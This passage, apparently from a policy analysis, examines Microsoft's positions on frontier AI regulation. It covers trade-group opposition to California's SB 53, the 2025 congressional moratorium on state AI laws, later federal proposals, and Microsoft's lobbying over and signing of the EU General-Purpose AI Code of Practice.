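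BSA had a stronger case on incident reporting. The August text would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. BSA gave the example of an employee who briefly got access through a clerical error and changed nothing. It feared that companies would send the state so many trivial reports that safety would not improve. It also found the definition of a dangerous capability too vague, because it included the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which an ordinary coding tool might do.

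Wiener fixed much of this on 5 September. Unauthorised access now counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. He also removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The Assembly committee still listed BSA (as the "Business Software Association") among the opponents on 11 September, but warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the amendments. BSA's letter therefore shows that it opposed the August bill, but it isn't clear that BSA would have opposed the law Newsom signed.

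The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet did respond to the new text, thanking Wiener for the changes but saying they would oppose the bill unless he amended it further. Their main complaint was that the $500 million revenue threshold let off small developers, who could also build dangerous models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek is a poor example because SB 53's compute threshold would probably have excluded it whatever its revenue. Its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The example does show a weakness of measuring models by compute that Microsoft had pointed out in the Blueprint. Smaller companies that cross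 the compute threshold still have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers under SB 53.

The three groups had several narrower objections:

- They called quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary and feared that hackers might steal them. The bill lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, and it exempts the summaries from public records requests, though that wouldn't stop a hacker.
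- They said existing law already protected whistleblowers. But that law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and a developer can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.
- They objected to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. The $1 million is a maximum that depends on how serious the violation is, although a grace period for harmless errors would have cost the public little.
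- They wanted the law to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model after an unrelated company has substantially modified it. This was a fair request for clarity.

None of these is an objection to state law as such. SB 53 lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict, so a company that wanted a national standard had a way to get one.

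### New York and Illinois

CCIA also called for a veto of the RAISE Act. So did the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, which said the act would be "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. That claim seems doubtful, because the act applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The American Innovators Network also opposed the act. Andreessen Horowitz, which issued a joint statement with Microsoft in November 2024, backs the network, but the statement covered general principles and did not commit Microsoft to opposing the act.

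Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modelled on the California and New York laws. It adds the annual outside audit that lobbying had removed from both. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will therefore start two years before the date BSA had called premature.

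The technology lobby fought the Illinois bill hard, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join in. OpenAI had come to see matching state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". The similarity of these laws weakens the complaint about a patchwork, at least for frontier developers, because a company can write one framework for all three states if they impose almost the same duties. Microsoft isn't known to have spoken for or against the Illinois law. In January, BSA (2026) still described federal action as urgent, while the Trump administration was trying to challenge or preempt state AI laws.

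### Whether a silent member shares its association's view

BSA, an association Microsoft belonged to, opposed SB 53 in a letter that doesn't show who asked for it. OpenAI was also a member, and the bill affected it more directly than almost any other member. IBM, another member, had opposed SB 1047 outright. Many of the others sell business software built on other companies' models and might have worried that developers would pass costs on to them.

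Still, Microsoft is one of the largest companies on that list, and BSA depends on its members' dues, so it has good reason to avoid upsetting the biggest. If Microsoft had strongly supported SB 53, BSA would probably have softened the letter or stayed out of the debate. It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft was willing to accept the opposition, but much less safe to infer that it agreed with the reasons, because BSA's case against regulating models contradicts what Microsoft had argued at length in the Blueprint.

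A trade group member can also disagree publicly, as Anthropic did. On 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's amendments, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, while TechNet, which had counted it as a member the year before, was still asking for changes. Like Microsoft, Anthropic preferred federal law, but it wrote that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without a legal duty, competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes, and noted that several developers, including Microsoft, already had practices similar to those the bill required.

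Anthropic's example shows that a developer could judge each state bill separately and explain its view in public, with little apparent harm to itself. Anthropic had asked for large changes to SB 1047, and one of its co-founders, Jack Clark, criticised the RAISE Act as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, so its example doesn't show that supporting state bills is the natural position for a responsible developer. Microsoft could have explained its view of SB 53 in a page, and could even have agreed with BSA about the audits while supporting the rest of the bill.

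Microsoft's silence fits the retreat reading better than the consistency reading, particularly on SB 53, where its association attacked outside audits and rules for models as such. But Microsoft may also have been silent because the law hardly applied to it. SB 53's duties fall on the company that trains a model, so Microsoft doesn't take them on by selling OpenAI's models. Even MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced a year later, may fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 80 billion active parameters, it would need more than 200 trillion tokens of training to reach the threshold by the same rule of thumb, and developers that published such figures in 2025 reported tens of trillions. Later stages of training also count and could make up some of the difference. Microsoft may therefore have left the argument to the companies that would have to comply, although as a large shareholder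 in OpenAI it had a financial interest in the result.

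## Whether Microsoft backed blocking state laws without a federal standard

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were still working on their frontier bills, US House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. They put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. A Microsoft lobbyist had said of SB 1047 that the company preferred a national law. The moratorium was national but contained no rules for AI developers, so Microsoft's response to it helps show what the company meant by that preference.

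### What the moratorium would have barred

Obsolete traces the idea to Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who had attacked Microsoft's licensing proposal in 2023. In a blog post a year later, he suggested a "learning period moratorium" on AI regulation.

The House text would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The ban would have covered both existing and new laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 laws the ban would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

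Exceptions would have let states enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, for example by simplifying permits, and general laws that treated AI in the same way as other systems with comparable functions. SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework would not have qualified, because it applies only to AI developers. California could have passed the bill but not enforced it.

Opponents of the moratorium doubted that even laws against fraud, which seem safer because they apply to everyone, would survive it. They argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, so a court would often have no comparable system to look at. Courts might not have accepted this argument, but companies could have tried it against many ordinary state laws.

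### The Senate's changes

The bill passed the House in May by a single vote. Republicans planned to pass it in the Senate through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. A ban on state AI laws isn't obviously a budget matter, so Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied it to $500 million of new federal money for broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what qualifies, allowed this and then reopened the decision. Obsolete reported that, after another revision, the ban applied only to states that took some of the new money. Those states would also have risked their share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund.

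This changed which states the moratorium was likely to affect. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the fund, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. New York could have turned down the new money at little cost and kept the right to enforce the RAISE Act. The Senate version would have been less effective than the House version at blocking state frontier AI laws, which mostly come from large, rich states.

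Several Republicans still objected, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from unauthorised AI imitation. She and Cruz negotiated a compromise that cut the pause to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But it also added a condition that laws must not create an "undue or disproportionate burden", which would have given companies a new ground for lawsuits. The trade union federation AFL-CIO (2025) told senators the compromise was "dangerously worse than the original version".

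Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, blamed the defeat on poor drafting and the constraints of reconciliation, and warned that most senators might still accept some ban on state AI laws.

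### Preemption with and without a replacement

Congress often overrides state law, but it usually replaces it with federal rules. In 1990, for example, it gave food companies one national set of labeling rules instead of many state ones. The moratorium would have removed the states' AI rules without replacing them.

Obsolete wrote that Congress had "never really done" this before, which is nearly right. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and reduced federal regulation of the same things. Congress wanted competition to set fares, and states could have prevented that by setting fares themselves. But the act dealt with the commercial side of flying, and airlines still needed aircraft certified by the Federal Aviation Administration. Smith had told senators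 in 2023 that frontier models needed something like that certification, but the moratorium included no such requirement.

The order in which Congress acts also affects what companies must offer in return for relief from state laws. If Congress replaces those laws with a federal standard, it has to settle companies' federal duties before they get that relief. If it suspends state laws first, a company that is happy with no regulation has little reason to help write a federal standard.

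In its comments on the AI Action Plan, TechNet proposed a middle course, a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Without a deadline for adopting those standards, the moratorium could have lasted indefinitely. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who became a leading supporter of the moratorium in the House, had recognised the difficulty that February, when he told a technology conference that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

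### Microsoft's part in the campaign

The best evidence of Microsoft's position is a statement by Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, in The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. The newspaper added it to the article on 24 June 2025, a week before the Senate vote. Humphries warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security" and said "we support federal preemption on frontier models and their security and safety". He also wanted states to have room to act in areas where they traditionally had.

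The next day, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quoted only Humphries's warning about fifty approaches, in an article about the industry's support for the moratorium. In that context he seems to endorse the ban, but his full statement describes something narrower. The moratorium covered almost every kind of AI, and most of the laws it would have blocked did not concern frontier models.

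The narrower position is less moderate than it sounds, because the state laws Humphries wanted to preempt were the ones closest to Microsoft's 2023 proposal, and he named no federal duty to replace them. He also didn't mention the moratorium, although the Senate was about to vote on it.

The evidence that Microsoft lobbied for the moratorium itself is second-hand. The Financial Times reported on 18 June that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year ban. It relied on unnamed sources, and none of the four companies would comment, according to AppleInsider. Other outlets' accounts of the report differ on who did the lobbying. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* refers to lobbyists for the companies, while Obsolete refers to one lobbyist acting for all four. AppleInsider attributes the lobbying to INCOMPAS, a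 trade association whose members include the four companies.

Microsoft supported the ban if it sent its own lobbyist to press for it. But if INCOMPAS did the lobbying, Microsoft may only have tolerated it, as it may have tolerated BSA's opposition to SB 53.

INCOMPAS's chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, called the moratorium "the right policy at the right time for American leadership". Bloomberg Government reported that companies had largely left the fight to INCOMPAS and groups like the US Chamber of Commerce. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that technology companies held back because they feared a request for blanket deregulation would look greedy, although they all wanted it. If so, Microsoft's public caution does not reliably show what it wanted in private. But the lobbyist was describing a whole industry and may not have known every company's view.

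Other evidence suggests that Microsoft was at least not leading the campaign. It hadn't asked for preemption in its AI Action Plan comments, and unlike its main rivals it didn't belong to TechNet. A political consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium, and so had no obvious reason to flatter Microsoft, told Obsolete that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic's lobbying was "pretty tame" compared with Meta and Andreessen Horowitz's.

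The Guardian first reported that Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had said that Trump's ban on state AI laws would "hold us back", but it corrected the story three days later. Horvitz had been talking about officials who might say that regulation would hold the country back. He wanted scientists to explain to them that regulation "can speed us up done properly". Someone can believe this and still prefer federal rules to state ones, so his remarks don't show a split within Microsoft over the moratorium. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports that he called for AI governance again in a February 2026 talk, but he is a scientist and doesn't run the company's lobbying.

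### Smith's answers to Cruz

At the Senate hearing of 8 May 2025, before the House text was public, Cruz asked the witnesses about pausing state laws for a ten-year "learning period". According to Fortune (2025), Smith offered measured support for "giving the country time", comparing it to the light regulation that had helped early internet commerce. He said many details still needed work, but that the industry would grow if the federal government could lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews".

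This is the closest Microsoft is known to have come in 2025 to naming a federal standard to go with limits on the states. Pre-release reviews had also been central to the Blueprint. But Smith didn't say who would carry them out, whether they would be compulsory, or what would happen to a model that did badly, and he didn't make them a condition for pausing state laws. Fortune noticed a change of tone from five years earlier, when he had praised Washington, Microsoft's home state, for a "significant breakthrough" after it passed a pioneering law on facial recognition.

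Smith was clearer in opposing government preapproval. Cruz told the witnesses that SB 1047 would have created "essentially a California DMV for AI model registration" and asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Smith agreed, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He added that the country had to "be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would slow innovation.

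The DMV is the state office that issues driving licences. In September 2023 Smith had compared the licence he wanted for frontier developers to a driving licence. A licence to deploy a model is a preapproval requirement, the kind of rule he was now warning the Senate about, and the word "including" shows that he didn't only have the states in mind. His answer was a brief reply to a loaded question, so it would be unwise to treat it as considered policy. Still, it is stronger evidence of a retreat from licensing than the lack of any mention of licensing in Microsoft's other statements of that period.

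Smith's two answers are compatible if he wanted to require developers to undergo reviews but did not want a failed review to block a release.

He does seem to have wanted some federal rules. Later in the hearing, he told Senator Todd Young of Indiana that the United States couldn't influence other countries' AI rules if it had none of its own. He said Congress had never passed a national privacy law, while Europe had passed two, and most large American companies now followed Europe's. "You must do something," he said. He suggested starting from Cruz's idea of a "lightweight approach" and building support around it.

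### One national rule

Microsoft can fairly claim it wanted national rules from the start. In his September testimony, Smith (2023) listed areas where "federal regulation and oversight seem particularly appropriate".

The national rule Microsoft supported in 2023 included a regulator, tests and a licence. A ban on state laws alone would have given developers uniform rules across the states without imposing any of those requirements on them.

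If a developer found before release that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the Blueprint would have required it to tell a federal regulator, which could have refused a licence. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it, would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. With the moratorium in force and no federal law, neither safeguard would have existed. Trump had revoked the federal duty to report safety tests that January, so the public would have depended mainly on the developer's own promises.

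Critics of the moratorium objected more to the lack of a federal standard than to national rules as such. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating* acknowledges that companies find uniform laws easier to follow and that AI regulation shouldn't be left to the states alone. It objects that Congress was removing the states' work without offering federal legislation to replace it. An open letter quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"* described picking between many state laws and one set of federal laws as a "false choice", because hardly any federal AI law existed.

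A supporter could reply that no state frontier law was in force in mid-2025 either, so the moratorium would not have changed the rules for frontier models while Congress worked on a standard. This would be a decent argument for a short pause, but the moratorium would have lasted ten years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Alvarez pointed out that there were no large language models ten years before the vote.

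The threat of conflicting state laws was also less pressing than Humphries suggested. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of AI laws that a company couldn't obey without breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of such a conflict. Companies usually follow the strictest rules that apply to them.

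Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued for preemption by pointing to the cost of complying with different state laws. He told Cruz that a patchwork gives more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*. If he is right, a company that wanted to keep rivals out should have welcomed the patchwork. Microsoft's support for preemption fits a wish to save money and avoid scrutiny better than a wish to keep rivals out.

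Microsoft could have said that it favoured national rules but opposed the moratorium without a federal plan, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did. He sympathised with the wish for simpler rules, but wrote in the New York Times that without a clear plan for a federal response the ban would produce "the worst of both worlds".

Microsoft publicly supported preempting state frontier AI laws without saying what should replace them, while a trade group it belonged to campaigned for the full ban. This counts against the reading that Microsoft's position was consistent. The evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft wanted a permanent gap in regulation, and Smith's remarks to Young suggest that it didn't.

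### Later attempts at preemption

The campaign to block state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, sees the moratorium debate as a sign of persistent pressure to centralise authority over AI. By August 2025, companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump called for a single federal standard.

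When that attempt failed too, Trump signed an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order again put state laws at risk before Congress had written a replacement. In June, Humphries had left open whether federal rules had to come first, so his statement doesn't show whether Microsoft would have welcomed the order.

In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The legal journal Just Security identified the framework's chief targets as state safety laws for frontier developers, which Humphries had also wanted to preempt. The framework offered little in return. A passage quoted in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, an online commentary, asked Congress to make sure that security agencies could understand frontier models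 and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers, but this request placed no duty on the companies.

Members of Congress then began to propose more federal regulation. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists transparency, audits and preemption among the draft's key provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the preemption would last three years and that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a stricter draft under negotiation in the Senate.

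| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules in their place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement for ten years | None |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Five-year pause in states that took new broadband money | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of laws that impose "undue burdens" | For frontier models, better-prepared security agencies |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Limited preemption for three years | Transparency duties and audits |
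| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal override | A duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |

The Senate refused to pause state AI laws, three states then passed frontier laws, and the federal proposals became stricter. This weakens the 2025 argument that Congress needed a pause before it could act. The state laws may have helped by giving companies a reason to bargain, but AI models also became much more capable over the same period, which may have mattered more.

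Microsoft doesn't appear to have commented on the Great American AI Act draft under its own name. BSA (2026), which had listed Microsoft as a member the previous August, called the draft "a credible and substantive effort". BSA had attacked outside audits as premature in California, yet it welcomed a federal draft that included audit provisions. This suggests that it would accept from Congress some of what it had opposed from a state, or that it thought preemption justified accepting those provisions. Either explanation would fit Microsoft's position, since the company had always wanted the same duties at national level, but BSA's praise for the whole draft is weak evidence of Microsoft's view on any part of it.

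That summer, Smith complained mainly about the federal government. In The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026), he described its approach to AI as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses couldn't plan without rules. His complaint didn't specify how strict a federal statute should be. Microsoft was more specific on 8 December 2026, seventeen months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when it proposed mandatory government testing and, according to Constantin, a power for officials to halt releases.

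## What signing the EU Code of Practice shows

While Congress debated blocking state AI laws, the European Union already had a binding law that covered frontier models. Microsoft signed the accompanying code of practice in the summer of 2025, about five weeks after Fred Humphries backed federal preemption of state laws on frontier AI.

### What Microsoft wanted from the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use and put the strictest duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme well, because their developers can't know every way customers will use them. In 2022 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, wanted to apply some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose models anyway.

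Microsoft objected in an open letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, arguing that the Act did not need separate rules for general-purpose AI, PYMNTS reported. In September 2022, BSA and nine other industry groups argued that general-purpose AI had many low-risk uses (Bordelon, 2022, *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"*). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says in *Byte by byte* (2023) that big technology companies tried to shift the duties to "downstream deployers", the businesses that use the models. By February 2023, both the Council and the European Parliament had put off the question. The group attributes this to the lobbying in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), although the rules were also hard to write.

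Three months later, in the Blueprint, Microsoft proposed separate rules for models and a licence for the most capable ones. It may have changed its mind. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime, and Smith wrote in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* that the company had concluded from a year of work with frontier models that regulation should follow the structure of the technology.

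That paper, published on 29 June 2023, adapted the Blueprint to Europe. Smith supported the AI Act's testing and monitoring duties for high-risk systems and wanted further obligations for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models". He also recommended customer checks, which the Act didn't expressly require. He wanted licensing for frontier models to be part of a voluntary code among the G7 countries, which signatories would then build into their national systems. He didn't ask the EU to put a licence for these models in the Act.

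This could eventually have produced licences in France, Germany and Italy, but any government could have declined to sign. In Washington, Microsoft had asked for a licensing law directly. The difference may have been partly tactical, since the Parliament had just voted on its version of the Act and a new licensing regime would have been a lot to add in the final negotiations.

Microsoft asked for many other changes in those negotiations. Its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of recommended amendments, is dated 11 September 2023, the day before Smith told US senators that a frontier developer should need a government licence. The paper doesn't mention licensing. By then Microsoft accepted that the Act should have rules for foundation models. It preferred the Parliament's version to the Council's but wanted lighter rules than the Parliament had proposed.

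Its most surprising request was to delete the references to "independent experts" in the rules on assessing models. Microsoft said it had promised to arrange outside audits of its own highly capable models, but that requiring outside experts for every foundation model would be disproportionate and that there were too few qualified auditors. The objection to covering every model is consistent with the Blueprint, which covered only a few. But Microsoft could have asked the EU to limit the requirement to those few models, and instead it asked to remove the references entirely. The Parliament's text also mentioned outside experts only as an example of an appropriate method, so it hardly imposed the "strict and blanket requirement" Microsoft objected to.

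Microsoft also wanted developers to reduce "identified" risks instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones. It argued, correctly, that a model developer can't foresee every use. But in the Blueprint it had based its case for regulation on abilities that developers fail to predict. A duty limited to identified risks gives developers less reason to look for others.

Finally, to protect open-source developers, it wanted to exempt models that aren't commercially deployed from several duties, including safety testing and registration in an EU database. But a model's ability to help someone make a virus doesn't depend on whether its developer sells it.

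### What the Code requires

The AI Act became law in 2024. It requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

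The Code fills in much of the detail that the Act leaves open. Independent experts wrote it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the same legal duties. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

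The procedure in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety and security framework. It defines levels of risk, says when the developer will test its models, and explains what it will do if a model reaches each level. The AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, gets a copy.
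2. The developer assesses the risks of each model. It must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
3. Qualified outside evaluators test the model as well. The developer can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.
4. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.
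5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks, normally before release.
6. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

If a developer finds that its model can help moderately skilled hackers attack a power grid, the Code requires it to deal with the danger and describe it to the AI Office. But if the developer concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. Under the licence Microsoft proposed in 2023, the regulator would have had to agree first.

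Together, the Act and the Code still cover more of the 2023 checklist than any of the American state laws.

| 2023 demand | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|
| Licence | No; the developer decides, though the Commission can later restrict or recall a model |
| New regulator | Yes, the AI Office |
| Notice of training runs | Mostly; developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will |
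| Risk assessments | Yes |
| Testing before release, with outsiders | Yes, with exceptions for outside testing |
| Deployment controls and monitoring | Yes |
| Licensed data centres, customer checks | No |
| International cooperation | Partly; one set of rules for 27 countries |

### Microsoft's objections to the drafts

Microsoft tried to loosen the Code before signing it. The German parliament's lobby register publishes papers that companies send to the federal government. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026) lists nine papers from Microsoft about the AI Act, dated December 2024 to March 2026.

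In April 2025 Microsoft sent the economy ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. Microsoft again wanted outside assessment to be optional. It thought the Code should encourage such assessment only when a model posed more risk than existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess that risk itself, and qualified assessors were available. With its large staff of specialists, Microsoft could have argued that it seldom lacked that expertise.

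Microsoft also opposed a duty to send the AI Office forecasts of a model's abilities and risks four weeks after first notifying it of the model. Training would often still be under way, and Microsoft thought the forecasts would be "premature, incomplete, and misleading". That criticism is fair for most early forecasts, but Microsoft had itself proposed early warnings to regulators in the Blueprint.

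Two other requests were to stop requiring reports of near misses and to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every developer must assess. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product.

The final Code kept harmful manipulation on its list of risks and made outside evaluation the default. Before the Code was final, *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, concluded that big technology companies had successfully lobbied for a much weaker text. Microsoft's papers show that it sought a weaker text, but it didn't get everything it wanted. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, so the European rules probably influenced which dangers the company looks for.

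On 23 June 2025, Microsoft sent the ministry *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft asked the EU to raise the threshold for systemic risk to 10²⁶ operations, which would have matched California's. It argued that the existing threshold covered less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also wanted developers to be able to use a test of capabilities instead of compute, an approach it had preferred since the Blueprint.

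The higher threshold could also have helped Microsoft as a developer. By the rule of thumb used earlier for California's law, MAI-Base-2 would cross the EU's threshold after about 21 trillion tokens of training, an ordinary amount for a large model in 2025. It would need ten times as many tokens to cross the threshold Microsoft proposed. Microsoft didn't announce that model until 16 months later, so the possible benefit doesn't establish a motive.

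Other requests in the June paper suited Microsoft's cloud business more directly. Microsoft wanted a model's original developer, not the platform selling access to it, to be responsible for complying with the rules for models. It also wanted open-source models to keep their exemption when another company charges for hosting them.

### The signature

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Eight days later, Smith told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." He added that Microsoft wanted to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). Signing was a real choice, since Meta refused that same day, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

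Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that Microsoft was among the first 26 or so signatories of the Code. The Commission's list shows no limit on Microsoft's signature, whereas it shows that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Microsoft isn't known to have announced any reservations.

The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed too, so signing didn't put Microsoft at a disadvantage. The safety chapter also required relatively little of Microsoft at first, because it was still relying heavily on models from OpenAI, which had its own duties as their developer. Microsoft could also build on the safety framework it had published five months earlier.

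The best evidence that Microsoft signed in good faith is that it accepted a duty it believed the law didn't impose. It had argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act by making outside assessment compulsory, and the final Code still normally required such assessment. Microsoft could perhaps have done the reverse of xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, by signing the other two and dealing with safety separately. It also signed even though, as Bertuzzi reported, the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to do so.

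Microsoft was therefore willing to accept demanding rules for frontier models where a law already existed. That is a weaker position than asking for such rules where no law exists, as Microsoft did in Washington in 2023. If Microsoft had wanted the United States to adopt the European duties, the summer of 2025 was a good time to say so. Congress was debating preemption, and Humphries could have named the Code as a possible federal standard.

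The signature also makes the cost of complying a less convincing explanation for Microsoft's silence on California's SB 53. BSA criticised the bill's outside audits on 21 August 2025, three weeks after the Commission listed Microsoft as a signatory. By then, for any model covered by both sets of rules, Microsoft had accepted outside testing in Europe and a risk assessment more detailed than California's. An audit would have been an extra expense, but much of the work would have overlapped with what Microsoft had already accepted in Europe.

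### Delay and simplification

Microsoft made its clearest request for more time before it signed the Code. The EU had planned to finish the Code by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but the Code was late. In its June paper, Microsoft asked for a grace period for companies that signed. The request was modest, and the Act already gave companies some leeway, since the Commission couldn't enforce those duties until August 2026.

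The EU then began work on a "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to simplify its digital laws, including the AI Act. Lobbyregister's *EU-Digitalomnibus Vorschlag der EU-Kommission* (2026) gives Microsoft's declared aim as mainly to modernise and clarify data protection law, and says little about the company's views on frontier models.

Two German trade associations to which Microsoft belongs wanted to delay parts of the AI Act. Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the duties for high-risk systems, which have little to do with the Code. eco, an association of internet companies, wanted the delay to cover general-purpose models too, arguing that separate timetables would create legal uncertainty. eco's proposal would have postponed the legal duties that Microsoft had signed the Code to meet.

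Microsoft may have had more to do with these papers than an ordinary member. It says in its Lobbyregister entry, *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2026), that it helps write its associations' position papers. The entry lists 50 memberships but doesn't specify which papers Microsoft worked on, so eco's request can't be attributed to Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory later accused big technology companies of shaping the EU's "roll-back of digital rights". The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Microsoft to comment but received no response, according to its page *Microsoft did not respond*.

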